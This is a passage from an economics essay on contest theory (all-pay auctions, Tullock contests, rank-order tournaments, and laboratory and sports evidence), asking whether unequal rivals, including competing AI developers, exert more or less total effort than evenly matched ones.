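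If two or more sides tie for the highest value, there may be many equilibria, but total effort equals that value in all of them. If one strong side faces two equal weaker ones, total effort differs between equilibria. With values of 200, 100 and 100, the formulas of Baye and colleagues put it between 72.4 and 75, and it is highest when one of the weaker sides stays out. Two rivals who each valued the prize at 100 would spend more, 100 in total. A later section considers excluding the strongest bidder and capping bids.

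The standard model also lets contestants spend any amount. Dziubiński and Jahn (2023), in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, analyze the case where effort comes in whole units and a coin toss settles ties. If two equal rivals value the prize at 100 units, their results imply that total effort averages between 98 and 100 units, close to the standard result. But if the architects can only spend in steps of $25,000, the commission is worth just four steps. In one equilibrium, each spends either nothing or two steps, with equal probability, and total effort averages $50,000. In another, each spends either one step or three, again with equal probability, and total effort averages $100,000. Developers who commit themselves to a few very large training runs may be closer to this case, where equal rivals can together spend less on average than the prize is worth.

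### When values are private

So far each side has known what winning is worth to the other. Suppose instead that each knows its own value but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Total effort then averages 33.3, the expected value of the lower of the two valuations, so the rivals no longer spend everything that the prize is worth to them. A contestant who values the prize highly can expect a profit, because the rival doesn't know how much the prize is worth to that contestant.

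The table compares the result of Yoon's formula for this case with the result for known values. For the private column, the numbers on the left are maximum values and the average value is half as large, so the changes within a column are more informative than the levels.

| Values, or maximum values | Total effort, known values | Total effort, private values |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 33.3 |
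| 110 and 110 | 110 | 36.7 |
| 120 and 100 | 91.7 | 36.3 |
| 200 and 100 | 75 | 43.3 |
| 150 and 50 | 33.3 | 23.6 |

Raising one side's maximum value from 100 to 120 increases total effort when values are private but reduces it when they are known. With private values, the stronger side's average effort rises from 16.7 to 19.3 and the weaker side's from 16.7 to 17.0. This is an example of Kirkegaard's finding that a small inequality can make both rivals work harder. A weaker side with a high value still has a real chance of winning, but it has to bid more because its rival may now bid more, while a weaker side with a low value may cut back.

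Kirkegaard shows that with any uncertainty, however small, total effort rises at first as one side becomes stronger than the other. In the uniform case, it keeps rising until the stronger side's maximum is about 12 times the weaker side's. Even with an overwhelming favourite, total effort is near 50, well above the 33.3 at parity.

The extra effort does not refute the standard result, because Yoon's separation shows that it comes from the larger stakes. The fair comparison for 120 and 100 is 110 and 110, which have the same sum. Inequality then lowers total effort by about 1 percent when values are private and by 17 percent when they are known. In the uniform case, the relative effect is zero at exact parity and negative everywhere else. For a broader family of distributions, Yoon proves this only for small inequalities.

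Parity therefore still maximises total effort in the uniform case when the sum of the maximums is fixed, but moving away from parity lowers effort as gradually as it does under the raffle rule. Developers surely know only roughly what winning is worth to one another, so small differences in motivation probably matter much less than the model with known values implies. Head starts can still have a large effect when values are private. In Kirkegaard (2012), *Favoritism in asymmetric contests*, total effort rises when the weaker side receives one.

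## Rank-order tournaments: how luck changes the effect of a lead

Luck plays no role in an all-pay auction, and in a Tullock contest it is built into the formula for the odds. Lazear and Rosen's rank-order tournament includes luck as a separate quantity, so we can use it to study how the effect of a lead depends on the amount of luck.

Suppose the quality of each architect's design is the sum of her work and her luck, and the better design wins a prize worth W. (In Lazear and Rosen's model, the loser is also paid, and W is the difference between the two payments.) The stronger architect also has a lead of d in quality, perhaps from drawings left over from an earlier project. Each unit of work adds one unit of quality but is harder than the one before, as the tenth hour of work is harder than the first.

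### Why effort depends on near ties

The stronger side does e₁ units of work and the weaker side e₂. The stronger side wins unless the weaker side is luckier by more than d + e₁ − e₂. Let G(z) be the probability that the difference in luck is less than z, and let g(z) be its density, which measures how likely the difference is to fall close to z. If C(e) is the cost of e units of work, the stronger side's expected gain is

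W·G(d + e₁ − e₂) − C(e₁).

Another unit of work raises its chance of winning by g(d + e₁ − e₂). It therefore stops where the cost of another unit, C′(e₁), equals W·g(d + e₁ − e₂). The weaker side wins whenever the stronger side does not, so another unit of its work shifts the odds by the same amount, and it stops where C′(e₂) equals W·g(d + e₁ − e₂) too. If both have the same costs, they must do the same amount of work. The two efforts then cancel, which leaves

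C′(e) = W·g(d).

An extra hour of work changes the result only if the side doing it would otherwise have lost narrowly. As *Robust Tournaments* (2025) puts it, "marginal incentives arise from near ties". When one side leads by d, a near tie happens only if the other side is luckier by about d, and g(d) measures how likely that is. This likelihood is the same for both sides, so the underdog has as much reason to work as the favourite.

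If each side's luck is an independent draw from the same distribution, whatever its shape, g reaches its maximum at zero, because the two draws are at least as likely to be close together as to differ by any other given amount. So when both sides choose fixed efforts, a lead never produces more effort than parity. Drugov and Ryvkin add that if g has a single peak, effort falls steadily as the lead grows.

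It matters here that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* examines a related model in which every unit costs the same. In that model, at most one side exerts any effort in equilibrium unless luck is small. If both did, they would face the same return and the same constant cost, so nothing would determine the level at which both stopped.

### How fast effort falls

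Let the cost of work be e²/2, so that the cost of another unit is simply e and the condition becomes e = W·g(d). If the difference in luck follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, then

e = W/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

The first factor is effort at parity. At a lead of one σ, effort falls to exp(−½), or 61 percent, of that level, and the stronger side wins 84 percent of the time. At a lead of two σ, effort falls to 14 percent of the parity level, and the stronger side wins 98 percent of the time. If each side's luck has a standard deviation of s, σ is about 1.41 times s, because σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two sides' luck.

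These percentages measure effort by the quality it adds. The cost of effort falls faster, to 37 percent of its parity level at a lead of one σ and 2 percent at two. A small lead still has little effect on effort. A lead of a quarter of σ produces odds of 60:40 and lowers the cost of effort by 6 percent from parity, compared with 4 percent at the same odds under the raffle rule.

Head starts work differently in a raffle, where even a small one reduces total effort. The tickets a contestant already holds make further tickets less valuable to her, so she buys fewer. In the tournament, another unit of quality improves a contestant's position relative to her rival by one unit, however much quality she already has, so a lead reduces effort only by making near ties rarer. A small lead built on past work would therefore reduce effort in an AI race if that work made the leader's next advance less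 valuable, but might have very little effect otherwise.

A bigger prize can cancel the effect of a lead. In Lazear and Rosen's model, an employer who pairs unequal workers without a full handicap has to widen the gap between the two payments. If luck is normally distributed and costs are as above, keeping effort at its parity level would take a prize 1.65 times as large when the lead is one σ, and 7.4 times as large when it is two. If the commercial or strategic stakes in AI grew while a gap opened, developers might work as hard as before.

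### The shape of luck

With another kind of luck, a lead makes no difference until it is nearly insurmountable. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the difference in luck is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2. Then g is ¼ across the whole range. Each side's effort is 0.25 at parity, and still 0.25 at a lead of 1.8, where the stronger side wins 95 percent of the time. Once the lead exceeds about 2.1, catching up costs the weaker side more than it is worth, and neither side exerts any effort. (Between about 1.9 and 2.1 there is no equilibrium in fixed efforts.)

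Economists often assume this uniform difference because it is easy to work with. Ewerhart and Serena (2023), in *On the (Im-)Possibility of Representing Probability Distributions*, show that it cannot arise from two independent draws from the same distribution. They also warn that it removes much of what makes the model a contest, because each side then gets the same return on each unit of quality, whatever the other side does.

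The difference between two independent uniform draws has a triangular distribution instead. If each architect's luck is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, effort is 0.5 at parity and falls linearly to 0.25 at a lead of 1. A lead of 0.1 reduces it by 5 percent. So under "uniform luck" a lead can have no effect or reduce effort from the start, depending on whether "uniform" describes the difference in luck or each side's own luck.

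The uniform difference does make sense when one side's good luck is the other's bad luck, as when a single judge's taste may lean towards either design. Ewerhart and Serena confirm that perfectly opposed uniform draws produce a uniform difference. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *By Law, Every Zero-Mean Risk Is the Difference of Two Equally Distributed Risks* that the difference can have any distribution with an average of zero if the draws need not be independent. Under some of these distributions, near ties are less likely between equals than between unequal rivals, so the guarantee that parity maximises effort depends on the draws being independent.

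How often extreme luck occurs also matters. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, point out that innovation often consists of a rare breakthrough after many failures, which gives the value of inventions a heavy tail. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much heavier tails. With a prize of 1 and Cauchy luck scaled to give the same effort at parity as normal luck with σ = 1, effort at a lead of 1 is 0.155 under Cauchy luck and 0.242 under normal luck. At a lead of 2 the two are almost equal, and at a lead of 4 effort is 0.015 under Cauchy luck and 0.0001 under normal luck. If AI progress depends on rare breakthroughs, a developer that is far behind has more reason to keep trying than the normal curve implies.

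### More luck calms close contests and enlivens lopsided ones

When luck varies more, a near tie between equals becomes less likely. But a near tie becomes more likely when one side is far ahead, because it takes a large difference in luck to offset a large lead, and such differences are more common. The table shows each side's effort when the prize is worth 1 and luck is normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the luck difference (σ) | Effort at parity | Effort at a lead of 1 | Effort at a lead of 2 | Stronger side's chance at a lead of 2 |
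|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.108 | 0.0003 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.242 | 0.054 | 97.7% |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.176 | 0.121 | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 69.1% |

Doubling σ from 1 to 2 halves effort at parity. At a lead of 2, it more than doubles effort, from 0.054 to 0.121, because the lead shrinks from two standard deviations to one. Doubling σ again, to 4, reduces effort to 0.088. The weaker side then has a fair chance of winning, but luck affects the result so much that extra effort changes it little. For any given lead, the formula gives the most effort when σ equals the lead.

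The effect of a lead in AI therefore depends on how much luck affects progress, as well as on the length of the lead. If more compute reliably produced a better model, σ would be small, so close rivals would push very hard and a follower a year behind might give up. If progress were erratic, a one-year gap would discourage the follower much less, but close rivals would also push less hard. Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants cannot choose how much luck they face, but a developer that is behind may be able to increase it by trying riskier methods, as a later section discusses.

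The standard deviation only roughly measures how much luck there is. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, compare a distribution that puts most of its weight near the middle with one that puts most of it at the two ends. The second has three times the variance, yet two equal rivals exert the same effort under both, because two draws from the second often land at the same end, which makes near ties just as common. Effort is sure to fall, for any number of equal rivals and any set of prizes, only when some percentiles of the luck distribution move further apart and no two move closer together.

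### How the tournament becomes a Tullock contest

*Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020) explains that luck multiplies effort in a Tullock contest but is added to effort in Lazear and Rosen's tournament. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a Tullock contest is a tournament in which each side's score is the logarithm of its effort plus luck.

The luck has to follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random draws, such as the highest flood in a year. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a simple formula. If β is the scale of the luck and the stronger side leads by d in log score, its chance of winning is

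p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + ln x₁ − ln x₂)/β)).

Multiplying top and bottom by the same quantity turns this into the general Tullock formula

p = a·x₁ʳ / (a·x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ), with r = 1/β and a = exp(d/β).

The exponent r, which measures decisiveness, is therefore the inverse of the amount of luck, and a lead that adds to the log score acts as a multiplier on the leader's effort.

The tournament also has the same rule for effort as a Tullock contest. The density of this difference in luck is p(1 − p)/β, or r·p(1 − p). The marginal cost of raising the log score is x, the amount a contestant already spends, because a small rise in the log score requires a proportional rise in spending. Setting this cost equal to the prize times the density gives the Tullock rule, x = r·V·p(1 − p). In both models, the two sides spend the same amount because a near tie is worth as much to one as to the other.

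Drugov and Ryvkin call this equality of efforts a knife-edge case. In *Simple equilibria in general contests*, Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2022) build a two-player model that includes both the Tullock contest and the tournament. In this model, greater inequality can raise effort.

### What happens as luck vanishes

The tournament formula breaks down when luck is close to zero. At parity it gives effort of 0.4/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, but nobody would knowingly spend more than the prize is worth. With a prize of 1 and a cost of e²/2, the formula fails once σ drops below about 0.4. Each side would then be spending nearly half the prize for an even chance of winning it, and would do better to reduce its effort and hope for luck. Lazear and Rosen acknowledge the problem in a footnote, concluding that such contests "are feasible only when chance is a significant factor".

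Below that point contestants have to randomise. As luck goes to zero, the tournament approaches the all-pay auction, as described in *Sequential All-Pay Auctions with Noisy Outputs* (Segev and Sela, 2011). *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives conditions under which every equilibrium of a contest has the same total effort and expected gains as the all-pay auction, even when a little luck remains.

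As luck shrinks, the peak in effort at parity changes from rounded to sharp. If the prize is 1, a lead of 0.1 lowers the total cost of effort by 1 percent when σ = 1 and by 4 percent when σ = 0.5. With no luck at all, neither side would exert more than 1.41 units of effort, since that costs the whole prize. The side ahead can guarantee a win with 1.31 units, which cost 0.86, so it expects to gain 0.14, while the side behind expects to gain nothing. The total cost of effort must then be 0.86, which is 14 percent less than at parity.

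### One scale of decisiveness

The three models can be ranked by how much luck affects who wins. Luck plays no part in the all-pay auction but a substantial part in the raffle. The tournament can fall anywhere between pure luck and no luck, depending on how large σ is compared with the work that the prize makes worthwhile. In the table, the prize is worth 100, and the stronger side gets 1.5 or 9 times as much work per dollar as the weaker side.

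| Decisiveness (r) | Total effort, equal rivals | Total effort, 1.5 times as productive | Total effort, 9 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 24.7 | 18.8 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 34.3 | 20.4 |
| 1 (raffle) | 50 | 48 | 18 |
| Above 2 (same average as the all-pay auction) | 100 | 66.7 | 11.1 |

Effort quadruples down the first column as the outcome depends less on luck. In the last column it rises slightly and then falls by almost half, so reducing luck can either raise or lower effort, as in the tournament. The smaller advantage lowers total effort by only 1 percent at r = 0.5, but its effect grows with each row down the table.

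Two people who agree about the size of a developer's lead could therefore disagree about whether it would slow the race, because they disagree about how decisive the race is. Models of AI races make their own assumptions about decisiveness, which a later section examines. A policy can also change decisiveness without changing the gap between developers. For example, if a government awarded a large contract strictly by test scores instead of by a panel's judgement, luck would probably matter less, and two closely matched developers would have more reason to race for it.

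## Cases in which unequal rivals exert more effort

A lead lowers total effort in Tullock contests, all-pay auctions and most tournaments. Drugov and Ryvkin argue that this pattern comes from the formulas economists tend to use and does not hold for contests in general. Their argument covers only contests in which both sides settle on fixed efforts, which excludes all-pay auctions.

### A tournament in which equal rivals work least

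In the tournaments described so far, the leader's advantage added to the quality of her design. Drugov and Ryvkin begin with an example in which it changes what work achieves: each unit of the stronger architect's work counts for more, and each unit of her rival's counts for less. If t₁ and t₂ measure the two architects' ability, the first wins with probability

p₁ = ½ + (t₁/t₂)·e₁ − (t₂/t₁)·e₂.

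The prize is worth 1 and e units of work cost e²/2, so another unit costs e. Another unit of the first architect's work raises her chance by t₁/t₂, so she stops at e₁ = t₁/t₂. By the same reasoning her rival stops at e₂ = t₂/t₁, and

total effort = t₁/t₂ + t₂/t₁.

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when the number is 1. Total effort is therefore lowest when the rivals are evenly matched.

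With Drugov and Ryvkin's numbers, the efforts they assume to be an equilibrium are one only at parity. If t₁/t₂ is 1.1, the weaker side gives up 0.41 for a 12 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and would do better to stay idle. The example works if luck matters more. The formula comes from a difference in luck that is equally likely to be anything from −½ to ½. If the range is −2 to 2 instead, each effort is a quarter as large, and the equilibrium exists as long as neither side is more than about 2.8 times as able as the other. Total effort is then 0.5 at parity and 0.625 when one architect is twice as able.

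Effort rises because, in the formula, a wider ability gap raises the stronger side's productivity by more than it lowers the weaker side's. When t₁/t₂ goes from 1 to 2, the stronger side's productivity doubles from 1 to 2, and the weaker side's halves from 1 to 0.5. Their sum rises from 2 to 2.5, and total effort grows in the same proportion. If the productivities had moved to 1.5 and 0.5 instead, their sum would still be 2 and total effort would not have changed.

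Unequal rivals exert more effort in this example partly because the difference in luck is uniformly distributed, so lopsided odds don't weaken anyone's incentive. If the difference is normally distributed, they weaken incentives, but total effort can still be higher than at parity if luck varies enough. When t₁/t₂ is 1.5, total effort is 7 percent higher than at parity if the standard deviation of the luck difference is 2, but 10 percent lower if it is 1.

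### Choosing what to hold fixed

Drugov and Ryvkin sort contest models by what happens to effort when two equal rivals both become stronger by the same amount. In some models their effort does not change, because only relative strength matters. Under the raffle rule, for example, two equally persuasive architects each spend 25 on a commission worth 100, however persuasive they are. In other models absolute strength matters too. If both architects value the commission at 200 instead of 100, each spends 50.

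When only relative strength matters, all equal pairs exert the same effort, so every unequal pair can be compared with that one benchmark. There is no single benchmark when absolute strength matters, because equal pairs can then differ in effort. Suppose two rivals under the raffle rule each value the prize at 100, so that total effort is 50. Raising one rival's value to 200 increases total effort to 66.7, while lowering it to 50 reduces total effort to 33.3. In both cases, one rival values the prize twice as much as the other, and the odds are 67:33. The table shows other ways to reach the same odds.

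| Values | What has not changed since 100 and 100 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | The higher value | 33.3 |
| 133.3 and 66.7 | The sum | 44.4 |
| 141.4 and 70.7 | The product | 47.1 |
| 150 and 75 | The harmonic mean | 50 |
| 200 and 100 | The lower value | 66.7 |

Each row holds a different kind of average fixed. Drugov and Ryvkin use the term "generalized mean" for any formula that rises with either of two numbers, treats them alike, and gives t when both are t. They prove that every model in which absolute strength matters has exactly one generalized mean for which an unequal pair exerts the same total effort as two equal rivals whose strength is the pair's mean. For prize values under the raffle rule, this is the harmonic mean, so inequality has no effect on total effort if the harmonic mean stays fixed. Inequality lowers total effort if the fixed average is one that is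 higher than the harmonic mean for unequal numbers, such as the ordinary average, and raises it if the fixed average is one that is lower.

Yoon separates absolute from relative effects by holding the ordinary average constant, and therefore finds that inequality reduces effort and that higher stakes can hide the reduction. But the model gives no reason to hold that average constant rather than another.

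A head start for one side raises the average head start as well as creating a gap, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the average for an effect of inequality. Under the raffle rule, a head start of 10 for one side lowers total effort from 50 to 40. Drugov and Ryvkin's formula for this case depends only on the sum of the head starts, so giving each side a head start of 5 would also lower total effort to 40, which means the gap does not cause the fall. But in an all-pay auction, equal head starts cancel out and total effort stays at 100, so the gap is responsible for the fall when only one side has a head start.

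### How a gap in AI capability opens

The same problem arises with a capability gap. Suppose two AI developers compete under the raffle rule for a prize worth 100, and each pays 1 per unit of research. Each buys 25 units. A gap could then open if export controls doubled the follower's costs or the leader found a way to halve its own.

| | Leader's research | Follower's research | Total research | Total spending |
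|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Follower's costs double | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Leader's costs halve | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 44.4 |

Doubling the follower's costs or halving the leader's makes the leader twice as productive per dollar as the follower, and either change cuts total spending by 11 percent, as the standard result predicts. But total research falls by a third when the follower's costs double and rises by a third when the leader's costs halve. If safety suffers because capability research uses up the money, total spending matters more. If it suffers because more capable systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them, the amount of research matters more, and a wider gap between rivals could make safety worse.

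### When one side speeds up and the other slows down

Drugov and Ryvkin show that, contrary to the usual explanation, it is unusual for inequality to make both sides cut back, even where it lowers total effort. In a model where only relative strength matters, strengthening both sides equally changes nothing. At parity the two sides are interchangeable, so a small gain in strength for either one has the same effect on total effort, and that effect must be close to zero. If one side works harder, the other must therefore ease off by nearly the same amount.

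In the repaired version of the example, each side exerts an effort of 0.25 when the two are evenly matched. When t₁/t₂ is 1.1, the stronger side's effort rises to 0.275 and the weaker side's falls to 0.227. The one common exception is a model in which both efforts fall together. It appears both as the Tullock contest with a gap in ability and as the tournament with a lead in quality.

The two sides' efforts also diverge when they value the prize differently, as in the raffle with values of 150 and 50. Even with values of 110 and 90, total effort is only 1 percent lower than when the values are equal, but the side that values the prize more raises its effort from 25 to 27.2, while the other lowers its effort to 22.3.

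With three or more contestants, who works hardest depends partly on how the contest awards prizes. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, studied tournaments in which stronger contestants tend to produce better results for the same effort. Stronger contestants work harder than weaker ones when only the best performer wins a prize, but weaker contestants work harder when everyone except the worst performer gets the same prize. With several equal prizes, contestants of middling strength may work hardest. If several AI developers can prosper and only the last one fails, the developer furthest behind may therefore work hardest.

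### When nobody knows exactly how able the rivals are

Bastani and colleagues found further cases in which inequality raises effort. In their model, output depends on skill and effort, and contestants know only how likely each level of skill is, not their own skill or their rival's. The two sides exert the same effort even if their skill distributions differ. That effort depends on how likely they are to be equally skilled and on how large a skill advantage one more unit of effort can offset.

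In one example, each architect's effort is added to her skill. The first architect's skill follows an exponential distribution, in which low values are the most likely, with an average of 0.75. The second architect's skill is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1, so it also averages 0.75. Each exerts an effort of 0.499. If the second architect's range shifts down by 0.0625, making her weaker on average, each architect's effort rises to 0.543, because the second architect's skill is now in a range where the first's is more likely to fall.

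This is weak evidence against the standard result. Moving the range up by one sixteenth would make the averages just as unequal but lower effort to 0.460. The architects were not evenly matched to begin with either, since they had the same average skill but different distributions. If both had the exponential distribution, each would exert 0.667, more than in any of the unequal versions. Whenever effort simply adds to skill and both sides settle on fixed efforts, an unequal pair never exerts more than the harder-working of the two equal pairs formed by copying one of its members. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

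Another of their examples does start with equal rivals. Skill now multiplies effort, and each rival's skill is normally distributed with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. When one rival's average rises to 1.5, each rival's effort rises from 0.38 to 0.47. But this also raises the pair's average skill from 0.5 to 1, and two equal rivals with an average skill of 1 would each exert 0.53. For a given average, inequality again lowers effort.

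Growing inequality could not raise effort indefinitely. *A General Framework for Studying Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019), an earlier version of the work, points out that the weaker side would eventually expect a loss and prefer to do nothing.

### When effort becomes costly only gradually

Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, poses a harder problem for the standard result because he varies inequality while holding average ability fixed. A sports league does something similar when it moves revenue from rich clubs to poor ones. He finds that inequality raises total effort unless the cost of effort rises steeply enough, in which case inequality lowers it. This holds whether or not contestants know one another's abilities. He uses an approximation that assumes contestants are nearly equal, so the result applies to small differences in ability.

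The repaired tournament shows why the cost of effort matters. Suppose each unit of one architect's work is worth 1.5 and each unit of the other's is worth 0.5, instead of 1 each. The table shows how total effort changes compared with when the architects are equal.

| Cost of e units of work | Change in total work | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| e^1.5/1.5 (climbs gently) | +25% | +75% |
| e²/2 | none | +25% |
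| e³/3 (climbs steeply) | −3% | +10% |

If costs rise slowly, the stronger architect can add a lot of work before it becomes too costly, and she adds more than her rival cuts. If costs rise steeply, she soon stops, and her rival cuts more than she adds. Drugov and Ryvkin use a version with steep costs as an example of inequality reducing effort, but inequality reduces effort there only if one counts units of work. Measured by what it costs, total effort rises in all three rows, because each unit the stronger side adds costs more than each unit the weaker side cuts.

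These figures assume that the difference in luck is uniformly distributed, so they leave out the effect of near ties becoming rarer. With normally distributed luck and a cost of e²/2, a small inequality of this kind raises the total cost only if the standard deviation is above about 1.26. An AI race might meet these conditions if progress depended heavily on luck and the leader could expand its research without running short of researchers or chips. The standard result would be more likely to hold in a more predictable race, or in one where both developers were already close to their limits.

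### Where the standard result is safe

Defenders of the standard result can reply that careful versions of it already allow for much of this. Drugov and Ryvkin quote a 2015 review of contest experiments by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta as an example of the common wisdom. But that review says inequality lowers total effort when "appropriately normalized depending on the contest", which accepts that something has to stay fixed. In the other review that Drugov and Ryvkin quote, Fu and Wu's remark about level playing fields describes only a tendency.

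Fu and Wu (2020) avoid the problem of averages in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, a later paper on handicaps, because an organiser who changes how much each side's effort counts can make the odds more even without changing what either side wants or can do. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, summarises their finding that with two contestants it is typically best to level the playing field completely.

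Kirkegaard also offers the fullest defence of the usual explanation. He studies a large family of contests that includes Tullock contests and most common tournaments. In this family, extra effort matters most to a contestant who is already working hard if the standard to beat is high, and to one who is doing little if the standard is low. When either side could match the other's chances of performing well by working hard enough, three results follow:

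- A contestant whose own ability and motivation stay the same works hardest against a rival who makes the odds even. Under the raffle rule, an architect who values the commission at 100 spends 25 against an equal, but 22.2 against a rival who values it at either 50 or 200.
- If the weaker side comes to value winning less, both sides cut back.
- If the stronger side comes to value winning more, it works harder, the weaker side cuts back, and the outcome becomes more lopsided.

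The usual explanation is therefore right about a follower who loses motivation, but only partly right about a leader who gains it. Kirkegaard agrees with Drugov and Ryvkin that no general conclusion about total effort follows.

These results can also fail when the rivals work in different ways, such as when one developer takes unconventional approaches and gets more variable results. Kirkegaard shows that even Bastani and colleagues' finding that both sides exert equal effort no longer holds if luck enters in two ways, with one kind multiplying effort and another adding to the result.

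Drugov and Ryvkin acknowledge that discouragement may also have psychological causes that these models leave out. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that laboratory experiments generally support the discouragement effect, although *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) found that people reduced their effort against stronger opponents but not against weaker ones.

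Whether the standard result holds therefore depends on both the kind of inequality and the kind of contest. The table compares the rivals' total effort with their total effort when they were evenly matched, before the difference arose.

| How the rivals come to differ | Kind of contest | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| One side's effort counts for more | Tullock contest | Lower |
| One side gains a lead that adds to its result | Tournament with independent luck | Never higher |
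| One side comes to value the prize less | Raffle, or all-pay auction with known values | Lower |
| One side comes to value the prize more | All-pay auction with known values | Lower |
| One side comes to value the prize more | Raffle | Higher |
| One side's work becomes more productive and the other's less | Tournament | Higher or lower, depending on luck and costs |

A lead in AI may combine several of these differences. A developer with the best model may also have the most customers, and therefore more to gain from staying ahead. Its lead in capability would tend to reduce effort, while its larger prize could increase it. In a race that resembled a raffle, the effect of the prize could be the stronger one, and the two developers together would then spend more than they did when they were evenly matched.

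## Tests of the effort result in laboratories, sport and work

An ideal test of the standard result would measure each rival's effort, make some pairs unequal at random and keep everything else the same. Laboratory experiments come close, because the experimenter sets the costs and the prize and observes each person's effort, but the stakes are small. Professional athletes compete for far more, but researchers see their scores and times instead of their effort, and cannot decide who faces whom.

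### Laboratory contests between unequal rivals

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt tested Lazear and Rosen's tournament in 1987 on 225 economics students at New York University. *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, a set of seminar slides by Preuß, Schweda and Worch, describes the experiment. Each student chose a number from 0 to 100 to represent effort and paid a cost that rose with its square. The experimenters then added a random amount from a range 80 units wide to represent luck, and the student with the higher total won the larger of two payments. Most groups repeated this 12 times.

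In one version, effort cost one student twice as much as the other. Suppose two equal students would each choose an effort of 40. If one student's costs double, the formulas that Preuß and colleagues give predict 32 for the student with normal costs and 16 for the other, so the total falls from 80 to 48. The higher costs alone account for 20 of the 32 lost units, because a student who earned a fixed amount per unit of effort would also cut back from 40 to 20 if costs doubled. The other 12 are lost because lopsided odds make near ties rarer.

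On average, evenly matched students chose about as much effort as the theory predicted. In the unequal tournament, both the stronger and the weaker students chose much more effort than predicted. Inequality therefore seems to have reduced effort less than the theory implies, and the weaker students did not give up.

Effort also varied widely around these averages, even among students in the same position. When the experimenters paid a fixed amount per unit instead of running a tournament, average effort was the same but its variance was less than a third as large. A student in a tournament has to guess what the rival will do, and people guess differently.

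Doubling one side's costs also lowers the pair's combined ability. Experiments with biased rules avoid this problem. Schotter and Weigelt (1992), in *Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action*, found that equal-opportunity rules, which stop an employer from favouring one group, raised the effort of all their subjects, including those who had been favoured. This is good evidence for the standard result, since the experimenters observed effort directly and changed only the odds.

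Few laboratory contests are as clean as this, but most point the same way, as Sheremeta's review reported.

### What happens when one side sees the gap

Contestants in these experiments choose their effort without seeing what the other side has done. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, describe two experiments in which contestants could see this. In one, Gill and Prowse had people take turns at a real task, so the second person knew the first one's result before starting. Those who saw a good result worked less.

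Silipo ran a simulated patent race in which the rivals could cooperate, and gave some of them a head start. Rivals often cooperated when they started level, but less so when one started ahead. Among pairs that competed, there were signs that the one behind tended to give up, as the standard explanation predicts. When the prize was small, cooperation usually broke down as the rivals neared the finish.

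Contest models assume that each side acts alone, so they leave out the possibility that AI developers cooperate. If equal rivals find it easier to agree to hold back, closely matched developers might be the most able to slow down together. This possibility deserves attention, but Silipo's subjects risked only small sums and could see how far each had got, so the experiment isn't enough to predict that developers would do the same.

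### Why people spend more than the theory predicts

In experiments with the raffle rule, people usually spend more than they would in equilibrium. One explanation is that they enjoy winning. Some people even bid for a prize worth nothing, and they tend to bid more for real prizes too. Dechenaux and colleagues warn that the same pattern could come from mistakes, since a person who misjudges a worthless prize may also misjudge a valuable one.

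Overspending is much less common in rank-order tournaments. Dechenaux and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, which discourages very high choices.
- Luck plays a large part, and people seem to dislike it. Subjects in a 2010 experiment by Nieken avoided the more variable of two kinds of luck even when it would have paid them to choose it.
- A contestant can win a tournament with no effort at all, which is virtually impossible in a raffle.

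Weaker players also overspend in at least some designs, including Bull, Schotter and Weigelt's unequal tournament. In all-pay auctions, Dechenaux and Mancini found that people who valued the prize least bid more aggressively against one rival than similar people had in an earlier experiment with six bidders. This makes sense because a low-value bidder in a large auction has several stronger rivals to beat.

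The effect of inequality on effort depends on who enjoys winning. If both architects in the raffle get an extra 30 of satisfaction from winning a commission worth 100, their total effort when evenly matched rises from 50 to 65, but an advantage of 1.5 still lowers it by 4 percent. Suppose instead that only the weaker architect gets extra satisfaction, from beating a favourite, and that winning is worth 150 to her. The odds are then even again, and total effort is 62.5, more than the 50 from two evenly matched architects who get no extra satisfaction. An underdog's extra satisfaction from winning could therefore hide or even reverse the effect of inequality.

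### Golfers facing Tiger Woods

In the best-known field test, Brown (2011) compared professional golfers' scores between 1999 and 2006 in tournaments that Tiger Woods entered and tournaments that he skipped. Other golfers did worse when he played. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), a press article on the study, reports her estimate that he would have won $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million if his rivals had played as well as usual.

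Brown measured scores, so her claim about effort depends on ruling out other explanations. According to Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, she found no sign that golfers took riskier shots against Woods, and no statistically significant sign that he intimidated them. His presence also made no difference to their scores when he was in a slump. But golfers might feel less nervous when Woods is playing badly, so this result is consistent with both the effort explanation and nerves.

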